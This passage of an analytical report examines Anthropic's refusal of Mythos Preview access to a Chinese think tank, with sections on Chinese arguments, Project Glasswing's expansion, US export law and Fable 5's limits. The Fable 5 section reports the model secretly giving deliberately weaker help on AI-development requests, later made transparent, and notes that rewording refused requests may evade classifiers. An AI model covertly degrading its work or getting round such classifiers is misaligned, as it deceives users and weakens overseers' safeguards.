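The fullest argument in that collection comes from China-based analysts at IDC, an international market research firm. They pointed out that Chinese finance, energy, government and healthcare all depend on open-source software and general-purpose operating systems, in which Mythos had already found many serious flaws. Members of Project Glasswing could use the model to find and fix such flaws quickly, while Chinese companies had to search for them without it, so their systems would stay vulnerable for longer.

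Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a Linux component that banks in both New York and Shanghai use. A Glasswing member in New York may be able to check its servers that day, while the Shanghai bank waits for a public fix. If an attacker discovers the flaw in the meantime, the Shanghai bank is the easier target. The wait becomes more dangerous as attackers get better AI models.

IDC's analysts also expected the gap to widen, because Glasswing members would share research and improve their tools while Chinese firms, already short of AI security specialists, worked alone. Anthropic's own reasoning gives this some support, since the company had restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, and defenders include security teams at Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

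The argument from shared risk is that Chinese access would benefit Americans too. *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived*, by Yang and Zhang, treated Mythos as a danger to the whole world, while the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly saw it as a way to stay ahead of China. According to Geopolitechs, American experts had told their Chinese counterparts at unofficial meetings that catastrophic AI risks have no borders. A successful attack on a large Chinese bank could hurt its foreign customers. This is a good reason to help China defend its systems, but the help could take forms other than access to Mythos.

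### The case against access

A security team that looks for flaws in Linux to protect its own servers also finds flaws that affect everyone else's. Anthropic could monitor the team's requests, but it could not control how the team, or a government agency that demanded the results, used them. An attacker would not need much skill, because Mythos Preview could build the exploits.

Even a customer with no interest in hacking could distil the model. From the Chinese side, the Founder Park article said that if the leading companies stopped selling their best models, trailing laboratories could no longer distil them and would struggle even to learn how they worked. *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times opinion piece by a former National Security Council official, argued that the United States needed to block Chinese access to the most advanced technology.

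A third objection concerns China's rules on software flaws, which took effect on 1 September 2021. They require companies that make software or network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report what they find, and the two-day duty does not apply to a bank that merely runs the software. The common description of the rules as a duty to report every flaw to the state within 48 hours is therefore too broad.

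The duty would still apply to many of the companies with the most to gain from Mythos. If a Chinese cloud company sells its own version of Linux, a flaw in the shared Linux code is also a flaw in its product. The company would have two days to tell the ministry, but a fix might take weeks. The ministry would then know about a weakness in servers worldwide before their owners could repair it.

In 2021, the ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had privately reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

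The 2021 rules describe reporting as a defensive measure and do not order the ministry to pass flaws to intelligence agencies. But China's intelligence law lets those agencies demand help from organisations, so Anthropic could not be sure that only defenders would see the reports. Chinese critics can fairly complain of a double standard, because American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but this does not reduce the risk to other countries' systems.

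### Help without the model

Chinese organisations can benefit from Mythos without using it. IDC's analysts wrote that Chinese companies could not obtain information about the flaws Mythos found or advice on fixing them. This may be true while a flaw is secret, but open-source developers publish their repairs for everyone. For example, Mythos found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A Chinese video site that installs the repaired version gets the same protection as an American one.

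Public fixes help only those who install them. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Ma noted in the state-run Global Times article *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* that Anthropic had discussed using Mythos to build attacks on known flaws that users had not yet patched. Chinese organisations that update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out, but their remedy is to update faster.

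Chinese-made software is a harder case. American companies in Project Glasswing have little reason to examine a payment app or factory controller sold only in China, so nobody may be looking for its flaws with a model as good as Mythos. Keeping the source code closed gives only partial protection, because Anthropic had also described exploiting programs without their source code. In April, Wen'an reassured readers that the published flaws could not empty their Alipay accounts or expose their WeChat messages, but those flaws were in other software. Wen'an might not have been able to offer the same reassurance if someone had used Mythos to examine the Chinese apps.

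As a compromise, Anthropic or an approved partner could test Chinese products and send the results to the makers, who could not distil the model because they would never use it. The makers would have to report any flaw to the ministry within two days. For products used only in China, this would mostly reveal weaknesses in China's own systems. Exported routers and cameras would be riskier, because the Chinese government might learn how to break into foreign customers' equipment before those customers could update it.

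Distrust could prevent even this arrangement. Thorough testing would work best with the source code, which Chinese companies might be unwilling to give an American firm. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts already feared that joint tests of AI models could be used to collect intelligence. Washington might also object to an American company repairing Chinese government software. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommended a strategy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". Private reports of flaws would fit this strategy well because the United States would keep its lead and could stop cooperating if China misused the information.

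The defensive argument makes a good case that Chinese users need prompt fixes, and a reasonable case that someone should test Chinese-made software. It gives weaker support to the request in Singapore, because the think tank that made it does not run a bank or a power grid. The think tank would have had a stronger case if it had asked on behalf of organisations that do and had proposed a way to supervise them.

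### What happened to the talks on AI safety

Neither government seems to have learned much from the 2024 dialogue in Geneva. Geopolitechs writes that the Americans focused on misuse and the Chinese on American restrictions, and that some Americans thought the Chinese delegation had too many diplomats. On 24 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing.

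At that meeting in May, the leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue. Bessent said they would also set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent thought China was interested in such rules because the United States was ahead.

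Geopolitechs considers Mythos an important reason AI safety returned to the agenda. The timing supports this, although the leaders already planned to meet and might have discussed AI anyway. News of the refusal in Singapore did not prevent the agreement, but by August China's exclusion from Mythos had become a separate grievance.

China and the United States discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called these regular talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to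 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel might eventually carry warnings about serious flaws, but the announcement included no commitment to that.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments were talking about AI much more than a year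 earlier, but none of the agreements they announced gave China access to American models.

### How close Chinese models have come

Most public estimates put Chinese developers less than a year behind, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, spring 2026 | 6 to 12 months behind | Chinese models and Mythos |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spring 2026 | About 8 months behind | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models |
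| Epoch AI, a research group | About 7 months behind on average | Chinese and American models in general |
| Zhou Hongyi of 360 | 20 to 30 percent behind | The best Chinese and Western models, on an unclear measure |
| Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, June 2026 | Level before the end of 2026 | A future Chinese model and Mythos |

Amodei's range runs from about November 2026 to the spring of 2027, so he and Tang may both be right. The gap looks much smaller on some standard tests. Geopolitechs reports that the best American model scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of everyday programming repairs, and the best Chinese model scored 78.8%. But a model can be good at repairing programs and poor at building exploits, as Claude Opus 4.6 was.

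The Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 makes the most specific claims about hacking. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that 360's flaw-hunting tool, Tu Long Feng, had flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities. The tool gets more out of weaker models by using them as agents. The total alone doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether the tool could exploit them. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to exploit flaws.

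Other Chinese companies are trying to match the model itself. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that China was getting close. By August, ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). Nobody seems to have published an independent test of a Chinese model on the simulated attacks that the British AI Security Institute used to test Mythos Preview. Until someone does, any claim that a Chinese model has caught up will rest on forecasts, general tests and its developer's own statements. Anthropic has since moved on to Mythos 5.2, so a Chinese model that equalled the April version might still be well behind.

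A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would give China's defenders what IDC's analysts said they lacked, if Beijing let them use it. It might also reverse the dispute over access, with China restricting foreign use of its models. ChinaTalk cites a 7 July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering such limits for the country's most advanced models. The regulators did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 openly later that month.

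## How the refusal compares with earlier policy and with other applicants

Anthropic did not need a new rule to turn down the think tank in Singapore, because its location rule already kept every Claude model out of mainland China. That April, the company was also refusing or delaying access to Mythos Preview for nearly everyone else. China's position became more unusual in June, when Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, apparently none of them Chinese.

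### The Singapore request and earlier cases

| Point of comparison | Chinese users under the earlier rules | The Singapore request |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted access | Anyone in China and, from September 2025, Chinese-controlled organisations elsewhere | A representative of a Chinese think tank |
| Which model | Claude models on general sale in other countries | Mythos Preview, open to roughly 50 organisations |
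| For what purpose | Irrelevant | Unknown, but relevant to selection |
| Possible grounds for refusal | Location or ownership | Location or lack of selection |

The refusal differed from earlier policy mainly in the model involved. Anthropic's regional policy covers every kind of user in China, so a think tank was not a new kind of applicant. Under the earlier rules, Anthropic refused an engineer in Shenzhen models that an engineer in Seoul could buy with a credit card, whereas neither could buy Mythos Preview.

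An applicant's purpose also mattered more in April. Under the location rule, neither a children's hospital nor a weapons laboratory in Beijing may use Claude for anything. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so it had a reason to ask what an applicant would do with it.

### Applying each filter separately

An institute in mainland China would have been ineligible for Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had sold it to the public like any other Claude model. The meeting took place in Singapore, where Anthropic does offer Claude, but that would not have helped an institute that wanted to use the model in China. The location rule was therefore enough for a refusal unless the think tank planned to work through an office or partner in a supported country, and none of the reports suggests that it did.

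The ownership threshold is irrelevant here, because a think tank doesn't normally have shareholders. Anthropic's general control test might matter if a Chinese institute applied through a body it owned in Singapore, but it makes no difference to an institute in China.

If Anthropic had added China to its list of supported places in March 2026, the think tank could have used Claude Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not selected the think tank. Not being selected was therefore also enough for a refusal. This obstacle is more flexible than location, since Anthropic could keep a French bank waiting in April and admit it in June without changing any rule. To admit the think tank, Anthropic would have had to select it and make an exception to its regional policy.

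Either filter was enough for a refusal, so it is hard to say which one caused it. Other applicants who faced only one filter can help to show how much each mattered. They can't show which filter Anthropic's staff had in mind in Singapore, or whether the staff also suspected that Beijing was behind the question. Any of these reasons would have led to the same answer, so telling them apart would take a record of the conversation or of Anthropic's internal discussions.

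The outcome of the refusal continued a policy dating from 2023, although the selection test was new and was not specific to China.

### Who else wanted Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restrictions on location and ownership generally did not exclude European regulators, Japanese banks or Indian software companies, so their experience is the best available evidence of the selection test's own effect.

The first group of participants was mostly American. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, although a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that spring, so being foreign did not automatically rule out access.

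On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British banks would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) described a similar plan for the rest of Europe.

The European plan stalled. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that European banks, software companies and governments still could not use Mythos to test their defences. Semafor reported the next day that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access. OpenAI had promised the EU its latest model, and the French developer Mistral was discussing a security model with European banks. The White House's reported opposition to a wider release may explain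 some of the delay.

The banks were still waiting a week later, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, about the threats Mythos posed to banks. China is a member of the board, so its regulators may have been able to learn something about those threats without using the model.

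Japan moved faster. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reported that Bessent spoke of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks. Semafor relayed a report that three banks already had it, but *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cited a source who said the banks were still waiting.

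At a press conference on 2 June, Finance Minister Katayama Satsuki confirmed that the Japanese government and "some Japanese financial institutions" now had access. She would not name the institutions and said the government had paid nothing (*Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026).

India is a closer parallel to China because it is a large country with a big software industry and had no company in the first group. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reported that Nasscom, the industry's association, had written to Anthropic asking it to include Indian firms. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, compared the threat from Mythos to that of war and told banks to secure their systems. The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*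 reported that the government was negotiating with both Anthropic and Washington.

Unlike the think tank's representative in Singapore, Nasscom and the Indian government were clearly asking on behalf of companies with systems to protect.

### The expansion of June 2026

Anthropic announced an expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June. The new members brought the total to about 200, but the company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

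The best public list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which cited one unnamed person. Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries*, relayed it:

- *Europe:* Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
- *Asia and the Pacific:* Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.
- *North America:* Canada.

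The Financial Times also named the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the NATO alliance, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported ENISA's access a day earlier. The list has 14 countries, but Anthropic's figure is "more than 15", so the list may be incomplete. China's absence from it is weak evidence by itself, but the location rule supports the same conclusion.

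Canada's admission is better documented than most because Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, confirmed it, telling reporters on 2 June that the Canadian government was now part of Project Glasswing. The government takes part through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026). iPhone in Canada's *Canada Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Early Claude Mythos AI Access* (2026), citing the Globe and Mail, reported that some Canadian companies would also get to use Mythos.

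Anthropic also wrote that it had chosen the new partners because a successful attack on any one's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it said, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintained software that other organisations relied on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

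Think tanks have no code of that kind, so the same standard would probably have excluded one in Paris. No report mentions a think tank from any country among the participants, or a non-Chinese one that applied, so the closest comparison with the Singapore case can't be made.

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which is not reported to have asked for access, would be a better test of how Anthropic treats China. It has hundreds of millions of customers, so an attack on it could easily reach the scale that Anthropic described. A Japanese bank of similar importance could be selected, but the location rule would exclude the Chinese bank before Anthropic considered its merits.

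### Was the exclusion of allies temporary?

The countries that joined on 2 June waited about eight weeks for Mythos Preview. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* treated India's inclusion as settled. But access to the next model soon became uncertain for everyone outside the United States.

Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. The order applied to a Canadian security agency as much as to a Chinese one. Fortune wrote that it might push foreign users towards open models, including Chinese ones.

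In late June, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 first to more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but this did not give foreign governments access to Mythos 5. India was still seeking access on 6 July and had begun testing critical software with other companies' models, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

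Anthropic kept widening access over the summer. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and announced plans to expand a programme that lets verified security professionals use the models with fewer restrictions (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

Many of America's allies were therefore excluded from Mythos Preview only temporarily, though their access to its successor depended on the US government as well as Anthropic. The June expansion and the return of Fable 5 both left the location rule in place, and no later announcement has offered Chinese organisations access. China remains excluded, although Anthropic could still change its list of supported countries.

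Most countries fall between these two groups. Anthropic sells Claude in Vietnam, for example, but Vietnam is not on the Financial Times' list. A Vietnamese bank may have had no more access to Mythos Preview than a Chinese bank did. But unlike a Chinese bank, it could use the ordinary Claude models and hope to be included in a later expansion, which Anthropic said would reach many more countries.

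### The limits on Fable 5

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 with restrictions. In news coverage, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic had built them to keep Chinese AI laboratories out of its most powerful public model. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that they were expected to make work harder for Chinese developers.

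The restrictions rely on classifiers, programs that check each request for any of four things: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on the most advanced AI models. The last category includes systems for training large models and the design of AI chips. At launch, Fable 5 openly passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For advanced AI development, it gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user.

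Anthropic estimated that this hidden measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The loudest objections came from Western researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic might secretly weaken a tool he used for work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

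Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected for a different reason. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI development, it should stop using its best model to develop AI and let everyone else use it. This is a serious objection if the policy aims to slow AI down in general, but it matters less if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because Anthropic's own progress then helps.

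Anthropic cited both safety and foreign competition. Its *System Card* (2026), a long safety document about the model, expresses concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. It does not name China when explaining the new limits. A spokesperson was more explicit about foreign rivals, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the United States and its allies had an advantage in chips and the software that runs them, and that adversaries should not be able to use Claude to improve their own.

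Chinese laboratories were probably among the intended targets, but the limits apply to everyone. A researcher in Boston who asks Fable 5 to design a training system for a large model can trigger the same classifier as a researcher in Hangzhou.

Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and stopped keeping the limits secret, but it left them in place. In its apps, Fable 5 now passes restricted requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer. In a follow-up to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

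The change probably made the limits a little easier to evade. A laboratory that sees a refusal can reword its request and try again, but one that gets a subtly poor answer may not realise anything is wrong. Honest users objected to the subtly poor answers because they had the same difficulty detecting them.

Most of this enforced old policy by new means. Anthropic already banned customers from building competing models with Claude, and had cited distillation as a concern since September 2025. The restriction on chip design seems to go further, because a chip is not a competing AI model. That restriction fits the aims Anthropic had stated since 2024, but there was no obvious equivalent in the company's earlier published rules for customers.

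A classifier can also block users whom the regional rules miss, because it examines the request rather than the user's location. If a laboratory in China gets past a location check with a convincing foreign account, the classifier can still block its work. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Shen that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work.

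That forecast may have been too strong. Anthropic later reported that Chinese laboratories had distilled Claude on a huge scale between May and July. But it is unclear how much of that copying involved Fable 5, which was on sale for only part of the period, rather than older models without the new classifiers.

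## The part played by the US government

No published export control required Anthropic to turn down the Chinese think tank in April 2026. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China and had an unenforced rule about model weights, but until June it had not applied export law to people who only used an AI model over the internet. Officials and Anthropic were already discussing who should get Mythos Preview in April, though, so the government could have influenced the refusal without a legal order.

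### What export law covered in April

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and companies need a licence to send them to certain destinations. An item can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

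The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added to the export control list the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule and had told officials not to enforce it.

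GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had begun withdrawing the rule but never finished. The rule was therefore still legally in effect in the spring of 2026, although the department's staff had instructions to ignore it.

Even strict enforcement would hardly have affected the request in Singapore, because hosted access does not transfer the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this point about Anthropic's later models in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He wrote that a control on weights would not apply to ordinary API users, though it would apply to many of Anthropic's foreign employees. The rule would have mattered only if the think tank had wanted a copy of the model, which is unlikely.

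### Why using a hosted model was not an export

BIS had been answering questions about hosted software for more than 15 years. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three of its advisory opinions:

- In 2009, BIS decided that a company that rents out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to create controlled technology and then downloads the result.
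- In 2011, it added that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it concluded that no export of software takes place when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners used without downloading. But the opinions dealt with particular facts, and BIS wrote none of them with AI models in mind. The Commerce Department therefore had some room to argue for treating Claude differently from accounting software, but it had not done so by April 2026. In January, Wise (2026) noted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

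The chip controls had the same gap. A Chinese company that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could still rent time on them in a foreign data centre. According to the National Law Review, BIS acknowledged in October 2023 that its chip rules did not cover such rentals, and the 2025 rule on weights was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on rented chips.

Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate. The House of Representatives passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A new version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it on 25 June, so it was not law when Anthropic refused the think tank.

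The bill would give BIS the power to require licences for remote access, but BIS would still have to write rules on which items and users the licences covered. The bill's sponsors talked mostly about chips. Senator David McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS lacked the authority to require a licence when foreigners used American chips remotely to train AI. If he was right, BIS had even less basis for requiring one when a foreign researcher typed questions into a finished model.

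Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the best case that existing law already applied. Export rules control certain information because of its content, regardless of who or what produced it. The article argues that if a user in China gets an American model to write controlled instructions for a missile guidance system, the developer has probably exported them. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions, and every one produced information that probably fell under at least one category of the military export rules.

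This argument is fairly strong for particular answers but much weaker for access as a whole, because a model that could write a working exploit might produce controlled material for one request and harmless code for the next thousand. The agencies had issued no guidance on the subject. A cautious lawyer at Anthropic could have cited the risk as a reason not to give a Chinese institute a hacking model, but this would have been the company's own judgement about unsettled law.

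The think tank's identity could also matter, because Anthropic could not lawfully have served it if American sanctions had blocked its property. Such sanctions generally forbid services as well as exports. Nobody has published the think tank's name, and no account of the meeting mentions sanctions.

Anthropic could have received a private order by April, even though there was no public rule. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and which the government does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But nobody has reported that Anthropic had received one by April, and lawyers who discussed the June order treated it as new. Greenberg Traurig's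 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

### Contacts over Mythos Preview

By June 2026, Anthropic had been working with the US government for nearly two years on testing models before release. It had also talked to officials about Mythos Preview around the time of the launch, so they knew early on what the model could do. Anthropic has not published what the officials said about who should use the model.

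On Friday 17 April, Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, at the White House, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the meeting "productive and constructive" and reports that the administration wanted wider access to the model. The administration wanted this access for the government itself. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court.

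Two days after the meeting, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos Preview. One of the sources said that others in the department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with it, though most organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. By mid-April, the government therefore had an interest in who got access both because it wanted to keep a dangerous tool away from its enemies and because it was a customer that wanted good service.

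Security worries grew when Bloomberg reported that outsiders had gained access to the model on launch day. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* attributes the story to a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* adds that Anthropic said it was investigating. Neither article links the intruders to China, but the incident gave officials a concrete reason to doubt that Anthropic could control a longer list of users.

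Anthropic wanted to expand the list anyway, from about 50 organisations to about 120. On 29 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg that night. The Journal attributed the opposition to security concerns and a possible shortage of computing power for the government's own use. The opposition is fairly well established, because officials or people close to the talks described it to two news organisations, but the reasons for it depend on the Journal's unnamed sources.

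Anthropic disputed the second ground. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, a spokesperson said that computing power was "not a constraint" and that the company was having "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". The spokesperson did not say whether Anthropic needed permission for the expansion or would go ahead regardless.

On 2 June, less than five weeks after the White House's objection became public, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed. Officials may have changed their minds after seeing the new candidates or Anthropic's security requirements. The episode shows that they had a say in who got Mythos Preview, but not that they had a veto.

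Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes ten weeks of close work on a new government policy for advanced AI, which puts the start at about 21 April. It gives a partial list of the offices Anthropic had dealt with, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and "relevant national security agencies". The list does not name the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy.

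### The reaction at the National Security Council

According to Telecom Live, which relays the New York Times report, NSC officials "reacted with alarm" when they heard about the exchange in Singapore. This is the only part of the story in which the NSC appears.

The wording suggests that the officials learned of the request after Anthropic had answered it. If so, they did not tell Anthropic how to answer. That timing would also fit their alarm, because they would have just learned that a Chinese institute wanted the model, and at least one US official thought that Beijing had approved the request.

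This evidence is useful, but it comes from unnamed sources through a short summary. The officials who were alarmed may not have been the ones who dealt with Anthropic, and someone at Commerce or the Treasury could have known about the request earlier. The reports also don't give the exact date of the Singapore meeting, which may have taken place before or after Amodei's visit to the White House. If the meeting came first, nothing said at the White House visit could have affected the refusal.

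### Three accounts of the refusal

| Account | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the refusal | A letter or instruction; officials who knew of the request before Anthropic answered; a company that points to a legal duty | None |
| Anthropic acted alone | A refusal that follows from its own rules; other refusals that no law required | Good evidence for both |
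| Anthropic acted alone, knowing what officials wanted | The same refusal; contacts in which officials made their wishes known | Contacts over Mythos Preview, but no known discussion of Chinese applicants before the refusal |

A government order to refuse would have been redundant, given Anthropic's location rule, and would be hard to reconcile with the NSC's surprise. Both objections could be met if officials had told Anthropic before the meeting, as a general condition, that no Chinese organisation should ever use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff would then have had their answer ready, and the NSC could still have been alarmed to hear that someone had asked. However, no report describes such a condition, and Anthropic's own rules would have led to the same result without it.

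Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the view that it acted alone in refusing a Chinese institute its most dangerous model. It barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, when no American law stopped them from using a hosted model, and it kept the ban after Commerce suspended its own ownership rule that November. Anthropic was often stricter than the government. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, complained in June that the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Amodei had opposed such sales for more than a year.

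It is still slightly misleading to say that Anthropic acted alone, because it was in regular contact with the White House. The company was trying to repair its relations with the Trump administration while fighting the Pentagon in court. Giving Mythos Preview to a Chinese think tank that month would have given its critics in Washington a strong argument against it, and Anthropic's staff would have understood this without being told.

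Cases where Anthropic's own rules left it a choice better show how much such knowledge affected its decisions. For example, Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 organisations, but the White House objected, and the company entered talks instead of admitting them. European banks that expected the model in April were still waiting in late May, possibly for the same reason. The government seems to have had a real influence in these cases.

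The Singapore request was different because Anthropic would have had to break its own policy to accept it. If the White House had not cared who used Mythos Preview, Anthropic could easily have admitted a Dutch bank sooner, but it would almost certainly still have refused an institute in Beijing. Knowing what officials wanted may have made the staff more certain of their answer, or quicker to give it, but the refusal did not depend on that knowledge.

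Two kinds of evidence could change this assessment. A message from a US official to Anthropic about Chinese applicants, dated before the meeting, would support the claim that the government ordered or at least requested the refusal. A record that Anthropic considered an exception for the think tank and dropped it after talking to US officials would show that the government affected the outcome even without an order.

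### The export order of 12 June

In June the government did order Anthropic to refuse people, but in very different circumstances. Policy had been changing from week to week. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump first delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he issued on 2 June expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, the administration imposed what critics called a licensing system on Anthropic alone.

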